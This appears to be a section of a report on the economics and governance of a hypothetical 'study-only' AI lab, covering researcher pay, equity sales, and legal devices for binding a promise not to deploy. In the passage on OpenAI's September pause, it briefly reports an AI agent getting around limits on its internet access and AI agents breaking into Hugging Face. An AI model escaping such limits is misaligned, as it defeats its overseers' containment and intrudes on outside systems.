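### Turning shares into cash

Shares are more useful to a researcher who can sell some before the company goes public. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff reportedly sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. By March 2026, investors valued it at $852 billion. Part of that increase was the new money they had put in, so the share price rose by a smaller percentage than the valuation.

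Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic planned to let employees sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports, from the company's prospectus, that selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about 180 million shares in April at $25.91 each, for $4.66 billion. By October some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so those who sold in April probably missed a large gain.

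Many Anthropic staff had options to buy shares at a fixed price, which averaged $2.89. At the end of June 2026, the company's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. Staff could already exercise $50.1 billion of that, while the other $48.1 billion depended mostly on staying at the company. That unexercisable portion averaged about $9 million for each of 5,300 employees, although early employees held much more than recent ones.

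An Anthropic researcher who left for a study-only lab this year might have to give up millions of dollars in unvested shares. But a researcher who has already sold shares could afford to work for a fraction of the market rate. The best time to recruit from Anthropic is probably a few years after its IPO, once its researchers have received most of their shares and can sell them.

Dagens PS reports that Altman ruled out listing OpenAI on the stock market in 2026, saying that safety work had to get further first. Some OpenAI researchers might prefer a smaller amount of cash now to shares they cannot freely sell.

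### Whether scientists accept lower pay

Economists have tested whether scientists will take less money for more scientific freedom. Comparing wages at firms that let scientists publish with wages at firms that don't can hide this trade-off, because the best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom, even if each of them could have earned more at a firm that didn't allow publishing.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern avoided this by asking biologists who were finishing postdoctoral work about all the job offers they had received. He could then compare offers to the same person, which cancels out differences in ability. In a simple form, the method estimates

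ln(*wᵢⱼ*) = *αᵢ* + *β* × *Sᵢⱼ* + *εᵢⱼ*

Here *wᵢⱼ* is the wage that employer *j* offers scientist *i*, *Sᵢⱼ* measures how far the job lets them take part in open science, such as by publishing, and *εᵢⱼ* is everything else. The term *αᵢ* captures whatever raises scientist *i*'s offers from every employer. If *β* is negative, the same scientist gets lower offers from more science-friendly employers.

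Suppose a strong biologist has offers of $100,000 from a firm that allows publishing and $120,000 from one that doesn't. To publish, the biologist would give up $20,000 a year. If a weaker biologist's only offer is $80,000 from a firm that doesn't allow publishing, the average offer is $100,000 with or without publishing, so comparing averages would miss that difference.

Stern found that job offers tended to pay less when they gave scientists more freedom to do and publish research. This held among non-university offers alone, and it depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person. The wage discount people usually quote from this research is about 25%.

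If the same proportion applied to AI researchers, a package worth $3.1 million would fall to about $2.3 million. This is encouraging for a study-only lab, but biology postdocs in the 1990s were in a very different position from AI researchers now. Stern's biologists were giving up a modest part of a modest salary, while an AI researcher might have to give up a chance at tens of millions of dollars and may not think of a sum that large as a percentage.

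The evidence on AI researchers is mixed. The big labs have hired more than 80 professors from American universities in the past few years, including philosophers and economists, according to a count by *The Atlantic* that 钟 relays. These professors left even though they already had the freedom to publish. Some may have wanted the labs' compute more than the money, and a study-only lab could also provide compute.

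Money alone does not keep researchers either. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to People in AI database figures cited by 宁明亮Seerning. One researcher with a reported $1.5 billion contract at Meta left for Anthropic in September 2026, according to Halk TV's *Rekor maaş yapay zekâ uzmanını elde tutmaya yetmedi*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. But his pay at Anthropic is not public, and the company's shares were about to become much easier to sell.

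Anthropic is the usual example of a lab that attracts people with its mission. OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to move there as Anthropic engineers were to move to OpenAI, according to the recruitment-data company SignalFire. Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150% in roughly a year, so at least 60% of them were newcomers. The low median tenure of 0.8 years is therefore not evidence that people leave quickly.

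It is very hard to tell whether people joined Anthropic for the mission or the money, because its shares were rising quickly throughout. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), Dario Amodei has warned staff internally that more and more people are joining for the money rather than the mission. A study-only lab would at least avoid this problem, because it would offer no equity upside.

### What a study-only lab could offer

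Compute per person is probably the lab's best offer to researchers, at least for a while. The plan for a single model includes $1.5 billion of research compute, or $15 million each for 100 researchers. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $2.2 million per employee. Its spending per researcher is higher because not all employees do research, but the study-only lab would still offer more per researcher in the year of the training run unless fewer than about one in seven Anthropic employees did research.

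The lead would disappear when the run ended. If the lab then rented 1,000 chips for its studies, at $26 million a year, each researcher would have $260,000 of compute a year. Someone who joined for the compute would then have good reason to leave.

The lab could also let its staff publish. It could be much more open than SSI, the best-known lab without a product, which has released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). It would still have to hold back findings that were dangerous to share or that a backer had paid to see first.

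Researchers at a study-only lab would have no release dates or customers, which may matter more to them than it sounds. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left in July 2026, saying that she was exhausted. But 新智元 says that within two days she was reported to be joining OpenAI to lead its research on AI that improves itself. She could presumably have found a calmer job, and if the reports are right, she chose a frontier lab with enormous amounts of compute instead.

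Some researchers want to know that nobody will misuse their work, and a study-only lab could give them a say in how it is used. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights. A study-only lab could give its staff similar votes on any proposal to deploy a model. This would cost nothing and might appeal to people who have left commercial labs over safety. Infobae mentions one, a safety manager who resigned from OpenAI in October and called its internal culture broken.

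The lab could not offer users, a new frontier model every few months, or a share of future profits. Researchers who enjoy seeing millions of people use their work would go elsewhere, and so would many who want to build the next model rather than spend three years studying the last one.

The lab's offer would also make it harder to keep researchers as they gained experience. A researcher who had helped with a frontier training run would become one of the one or two thousand people every other lab wants to hire, and the study-only lab would have no unvested shares to keep them. Researchers who left would take their knowledge with them. 智能涌现 reports that some Chinese researchers already reveal their team's methods while interviewing for other jobs.

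### What SSI shows about hiring

SSI hired more than 50 people without a product, which is good evidence that some very capable researchers don't need one. With about $8 billion in funding, it has around $160 million for each of them, so it can offer compute per person that few labs could match.

SSI is much weaker evidence that people would join without equity. It has not said how it pays its staff, but start-ups almost always give shares to early employees, and SSI presumably does too. If it set aside 10% of the company for 50 people, each person's shares would be worth $64 million on paper at the $32 billion valuation. They may never see that money, but almost anyone would consider it when choosing a job.

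SSI also lost its chief executive. Daniel Gross, one of its three founders, left in 2025 to join Meta's new superintelligence lab. He presumably owned a large stake in SSI, which investors had recently valued at $32 billion, but he left anyway. His reasons are not public. He may have preferred to build products, doubted SSI's plan, or received a very good offer, and we can't tell from one departure which of these would matter to other people.

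A lab with products can lose founders too. By the time Weng left, Thinking Machines had lost four of its co-founders within a year, despite its large funding round and its own model. SSI has done rather well by comparison, keeping Sutskever and Levy. Neither case is much evidence about a lab whose staff know from the start that their shares will never pay.

### Replacing equity with cash

If the lab paid 100 researchers $2 million a year each, it would spend $200 million a year on them. Anthropic would spend that much on compute from SpaceXAI in about two days, at the $3.1 billion a month that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes from the prospectus.

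Over three years, these researchers would cost $600 million, equal to 40% of the $1.5 billion cost of research compute for one frontier model. The earlier budget of $900 million for 300 staff would then leave $100 million a year for offices, data and the other 200 people, which is tight but possible.

Researcher pay would be a small share of costs for a lab that trained a new frontier model every year. If compute costs tripled each year, the lab would need $60 billion for four years of research compute, and $800 million for its 100 researchers would add little more than 1%.

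Whether $2 million is enough depends on what researchers think their shares elsewhere are worth. Using the London averages, a rough formula for the cash that would match an OpenAI package is:

*C* = 1.06 + 2 × *g* × *d*

*C* is the yearly cash in millions of dollars, and the numbers are the average salary and share award. The researcher expects the shares to be worth *g* times their present value by the time they can be sold. The factor *d*, between 0 and 1, discounts them for risk and the wait.

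| What the researcher expects | *g* | *d* | Cash per year | 100 researchers, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares halve in value | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1.56 million | $468 million |
| Shares keep their value | 1 | 0.5 | $2.06 million | $618 million |
| Shares keep their value, and the risk doesn't matter | 1 | 1 | $3.06 million | $918 million |
| Shares triple | 3 | 0.5 | $4.06 million | $1.2 billion |

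An offer of $2 million matches the average package for a researcher who expects no growth in the equity's value. An optimistic researcher would want $4 million, and researchers would then cost almost as much as the compute. Someone who had watched Anthropic's valuation climb during 2026 might well be optimistic, so the lab would do better to recruit people who think AI companies are overvalued.

The lab could also pay different people different amounts. It needs perhaps 20 specialists who have trained frontier models, and only until its own run is finished. Paying them $10 million each for one year would cost $200 million. Paying 80 researchers $1 million a year each to study the model would cost $240 million over three years. The total of $440 million is less than the $600 million for paying everyone $2 million a year, and the training team would earn roughly what Xataka reports for top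 researchers. Saving much on these specialists would be a mistake, because one badly planned run could waste the whole $500 million.

The researchers who study the model might cost even less. Only about 26% of American life-science postdocs find faculty jobs, according to The Transmitter, so many trained scientists are looking for somewhere to do research. At $300,000 a year, the lab would pay them about five times a new postdoc's base wage, though most would have to learn a lot about AI. The lab could also hire outside California. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, says one software engineer in Silicon Valley costs as much as three or four equally good ones in Europe. But OpenAI's London accounts suggest that this discount is smaller for the most sought-after people.

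Donors might be harder to persuade than researchers. A payroll of $200 million a year is at the low end of what donors probably give to the whole field of AI safety. Many of them also fund nonprofits whose staff earn far less, and those nonprofits would have to compete for staff with a lab that paid several times as much, possibly with money from the same donors. Pay matters even more for a lab that only studies open-weight models, since staff are about two-thirds of its budget. The smallest plan, with 50 people, would cost $229 million over three years if each person were paid $1 million a year, and $379 million if each were paid $2 million. That lab could probably pay the lower amount, since it would not need anyone who has led a frontier training run.

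## Whether a promise not to deploy would outlast the need for money

Donors who paid for a study-only lab, and researchers who gave up shares to work there, would depend on the lab keeping its promise for years. At first the lab gives up no revenue by keeping the promise, because it has no model to sell. Once it has trained one, it has spent the money whether or not it deploys the model, and it owns something that other companies sell for billions of dollars a year.

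The lab is likely to be short of cash just after it finishes training a model, because it has paid for one run and may want to start another. The model will also never be worth more than it is then. A promise that the founders make when the lab opens is therefore weak evidence of what the lab will do two or three years later, even if they are sincere.

### How the temptation grows

Suppose a lab trains a new frontier model every year. Research compute costs $1.5 billion for the first model and triples with each new model, as assumed earlier. Donors will pay each year's compute bill up to $5 billion, but will leave if the lab sells anything.

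Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what selling could bring in. In the first half of 2026, after paying for serving, marketing and resellers, Anthropic kept about $1.80 for every dollar it spent on research compute. If the lab did as well, its position would be as follows, in billions of dollars:

| | After the first model | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute for the finished model | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
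| Research compute for the next model | 4.5 | 13.5 | 40.5 |
| What donors will pay | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shortfall if the lab keeps its promise | 0 | 8.5 | 35.5 |
| A year's income from selling the finished model | 2.7 | 8.1 | 24.3 |
| Gain from breaking the promise | −1.8 | 3.1 | 19.3 |

The last column assumes that somebody covered the $8.5 billion shortfall for the third model. The lab would lose money by selling after the first model. It would gain $3.1 billion by selling a year later, and a lab with sales could probably raise the rest from investors. A penalty would have to exceed $19 billion to deter the lab after the third model, and the lab could not pay that much.

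A newcomer would probably sell much less than Anthropic. If it sold at half Anthropic's rate, breaking the promise would not be profitable until after the third model, so the promise might last a year longer.

A lab that trains one model and then stops is in a much better position to keep the promise. It has no next run to pay for, and if it has the money for three years of study before training starts, it doesn't need to raise more. Its model would also lose value quickly. The best open-weight models are perhaps four to seven months behind the closed ones, so within a year or so customers could probably download something as good for free. The lab therefore mainly has to keep its promise through that first year. The biggest danger is that training goes over budget and uses up the money for the study while the model is still new.

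Investors would weaken the promise because they would have good reason to prefer one the lab could later drop. In the earlier valuation, a successful lab was worth $50 billion if it sold only discoveries and $2 trillion if it could sell its models. A one-in-forty chance that the lab drops its promise would be worth as much to investors as the whole discovery business.

### Who can enforce a promise, and who can waive it

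A lab could use several legal devices to bind itself, and some of them work together.

| Device | Who could enforce the promise | Who could waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Control by a nonprofit | The nonprofit's directors | The same directors, within the limits of charity law |
| Charitable-purpose law | State attorneys general, and sometimes donors | Attorneys general or courts, by accepting new terms |
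| Public benefit corporation | Directors, and shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders, by voting to change the charter |
| A trust like Anthropic's | Trustees, by replacing directors | Whoever can overrule the trustees |
| Contract with investors or donors | The funders who signed it | The same funders |
| State ownership | The government | The same government or a later one |
| Licence condition | A regulator | The regulator, or legislators who change the law |

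In most of these cases, the people who can enforce the promise can also waive it, so it is much weaker if they would gain from a sale. Investors would gain, so a contract with them offers almost no protection.

Donors would not gain from deployment, but they would have to choose the penalty for it carefully. It would be better for them, or an independent trustee, to own the weights and lend them to the lab than to require repayment if the lab deploys. By then the lab would have spent the money on compute and its only valuable asset would be the model, so a demand for repayment could push it into selling even more.

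A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Because they only have to weigh the two, they could sell the model and argue that the income would pay for more research. Shareholders can also drop the purpose. Gadinis (2026) notes in slides for a law class that Musk's AI company, xAI, was a Nevada public benefit corporation for only about a year before it became an ordinary company.

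A training licence that forbids release is probably the strongest legal device, because the regulator doesn't need the lab's income. Governments can act quickly when they want to stop a deployment, as the United States did in June 2026 when it restricted two of Anthropic's models. But a law would have to be passed first, and a government could make an exception when it wanted the model for itself, as it also could if it owned the lab.

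The lab could also make its model harder to sell by skipping the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant and hiring nobody who knows how to serve customers. This would slow the founders down if they changed their minds, but a large company that bought the weights could do the training and serve customers itself.

A veto is also much weaker if somebody else controls the asset. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, found only three companies that take investors' money and also let self-appointed guardians of a mission override those investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave independent directors power to protect the brand's social mission, but kept control of operations and finance. In 2021, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its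 Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to go on selling the ice cream in Israel for ever, the opposite of what the directors wanted. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.)

If an AI lab's trustees had a veto but the company held the weights, its managers or a new owner could perhaps get around the trustees in a similar way.

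Fried and Reiter contrast these three with Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have mission-driven owners and no outside investors. A study-only lab that accepted only donations would be in this safer group.

### What charity law did for OpenAI

OpenAI also began without investors, but took them on in 2019. Its nonprofit board kept formal control and used it in November 2023 to fire Altman, apparently in part over safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). The board reinstated Altman, and all but one of the original directors left.

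OpenAI's drift toward profit did not require a shareholder vote. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, blames "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with a large stake in a company's future profits. It argues that Anthropic has the same weakness, since both companies limited the power of shareholders but not of these other groups. A study-only lab whose staff own no valuable shares would be less exposed, so the lack of equity that makes its researchers hard to pay would also make its promise not to deploy somewhat safer. Researchers could still threaten to leave if the money ran out.

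In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director, and its safety committee can veto decisions about safety. The foundation also received a stake in the corporation worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Delaware and California regulate the nonprofit, and their attorneys general required it to keep its focus on safety and security.

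Charity law restrained OpenAI. Fried and Reiter think the company struggled to curb its guardians' power in 2025 because it had started as a regulated nonprofit. A company that had started with investors could simply have changed its charter.

The attorneys general protected the nonprofit's control of OpenAI but did not try to stop the company from selling its models. The nonprofit's purpose, to make sure that AI benefits humanity, is broad enough to include a chatbot business. A study-only lab would need a much narrower purpose, such as research on models that no outsider may use.

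A study-only lab's donors would also have to consider who will be in charge later. Fried told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the 2023 board was, that Altman chose the current board, and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. He does not expect them to do anything drastic soon. But if OpenAI struggled to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. This is only a prediction, but donors should worry about the same situation, because a lab that badly needs money can ask a regulator to relax its terms.

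### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case tested whether a donor can enforce a charity's promises. The main lesson so far is that a donor has to sue quickly. An advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI abandon its mission. An antitrust question about how OpenAI and Microsoft had raised money remained open.

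The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains that Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment. He filed in 2024 and argued that he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. He wanted up to $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

OpenAI changed in steps between 2019 and 2025. Musk explained his delay in suing by telling the court that suspecting somebody might steal your car is different from seeing them do it. The jury did not accept this reason, and donors to other charities will face the same problem if they wait to see how a gradual change turns out.

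Donors to a study-only lab could avoid part of this problem if the lab promised that no outsider would ever use its models. Signing a first customer would clearly break that promise, so nobody would have to argue about when the mission changed. Quieter breaches, such as sharing a model with a friendly government, would be harder to spot, so donors would need a right to inspect the lab.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

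Anthropic deliberately set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors, while the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, though the directors they elect could.

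The trustees have not always used their full power. In October 2026, shortly before the listing, the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty. The director who held it had resigned in May, leaving three directors from the Trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Critics have long suspected that shareholders could get rid of the Trust. After reading Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, loops found no way to do this without the Trust's consent and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and said in May that a supermajority of shareholders held it. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. They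 have the most to gain from selling Claude. The founders plan to give away most of their shares, but higher sales would also make those gifts larger.

Fried and Reiter see a good reason for the switch, because guardians whom investors can remove are less likely to do something reckless. But those guardians are also more likely to give in when the mission gets expensive. A study-only lab without investors could leave the switch out because it has nobody to reassure.

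loops also reports that Anthropic must notify the Trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. A study-only lab could go further by requiring the trustees' consent and letting them hold the weights.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once made a promise much closer to the one a study-only lab would make. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied the training of more capable models to stronger safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an independent newsletter, quotes a line from the policy that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. In the same newsletter, a critic of the company claims that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses, who was tied up so that he couldn't steer towards the sirens. This account is second-hand, but it suggests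 that some staff took the policy as a firm commitment.

Anthropic had written the policy itself and could change it. In February 2026, it revised the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

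The newsletter puts Anthropic's value at about $4 billion when it made the pledge. In the month it dropped the pledge, the company was planning a share sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion. If valuation is a fair measure of what a pause would put at risk, the promise had come to cost almost ninety times as much to keep. A study-only lab's promise would also cost more to keep if the lab kept training better models.

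Anthropic took a similar position later in the year. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other labs do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

### OpenAI's September pause

Labs have also given up money for safety. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it could have sold.

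OpenAI mentions the cost without giving a figure. It had a reason to stress that cost, because it was arguing for shared standards that would also bind its rivals. Continuing would also have been risky, since its agents had already broken into Hugging Face that summer. Still, OpenAI gave up training time in a close race, and its rivals did not have to.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it must have resumed much of the paused work within about two months. The pause is good evidence that a rich lab will sometimes give up income for safety, but a study-only lab would have to do so permanently, with no sales to fall back on.

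### Changing course for good reasons

A lab that changes its plans because it has learned something has not necessarily betrayed anyone. Anthropic could fairly argue that a pledge to pause made more sense in 2023, when other developers might have followed, than in 2026, when they would probably have carried on. Similarly, Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two companies have guardians, other companies will quickly take the profitable opportunities that those companies turn down, and society will gain little. Sutskever also gave a reason other than money for moving towards gradual release.

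A study-only lab might similarly find that its model could help hospitals, or help software companies fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Trustees who refused every exception might then do more harm than good, which is the risk Fried and Reiter see in guardians who answer to nobody.

A lab often has both good reasons and financial reasons to deploy a model, as OpenAI did when it began selling access to its models in 2020. People inside a lab that is running out of money may find the arguments for release more convincing without noticing why.

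The lab could separate the decision to release a model from the need for money by agreeing in advance never to keep the income. An independent panel could allow a release if it thought the benefits were large enough, but all the proceeds would go to an unrelated charity the founders had named at the start. The income from selling in the table above would then be zero, so breaking the promise would never be profitable. The rule would also have to cover new investment, because a lab could release a model for free and then raise billions on its success.

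The named charity would also have a strong reason to sue if the lab tried to keep the money, unlike most of the people who could enforce the other devices. But the charity would gain from a release, so it should have no say in whether one happens.
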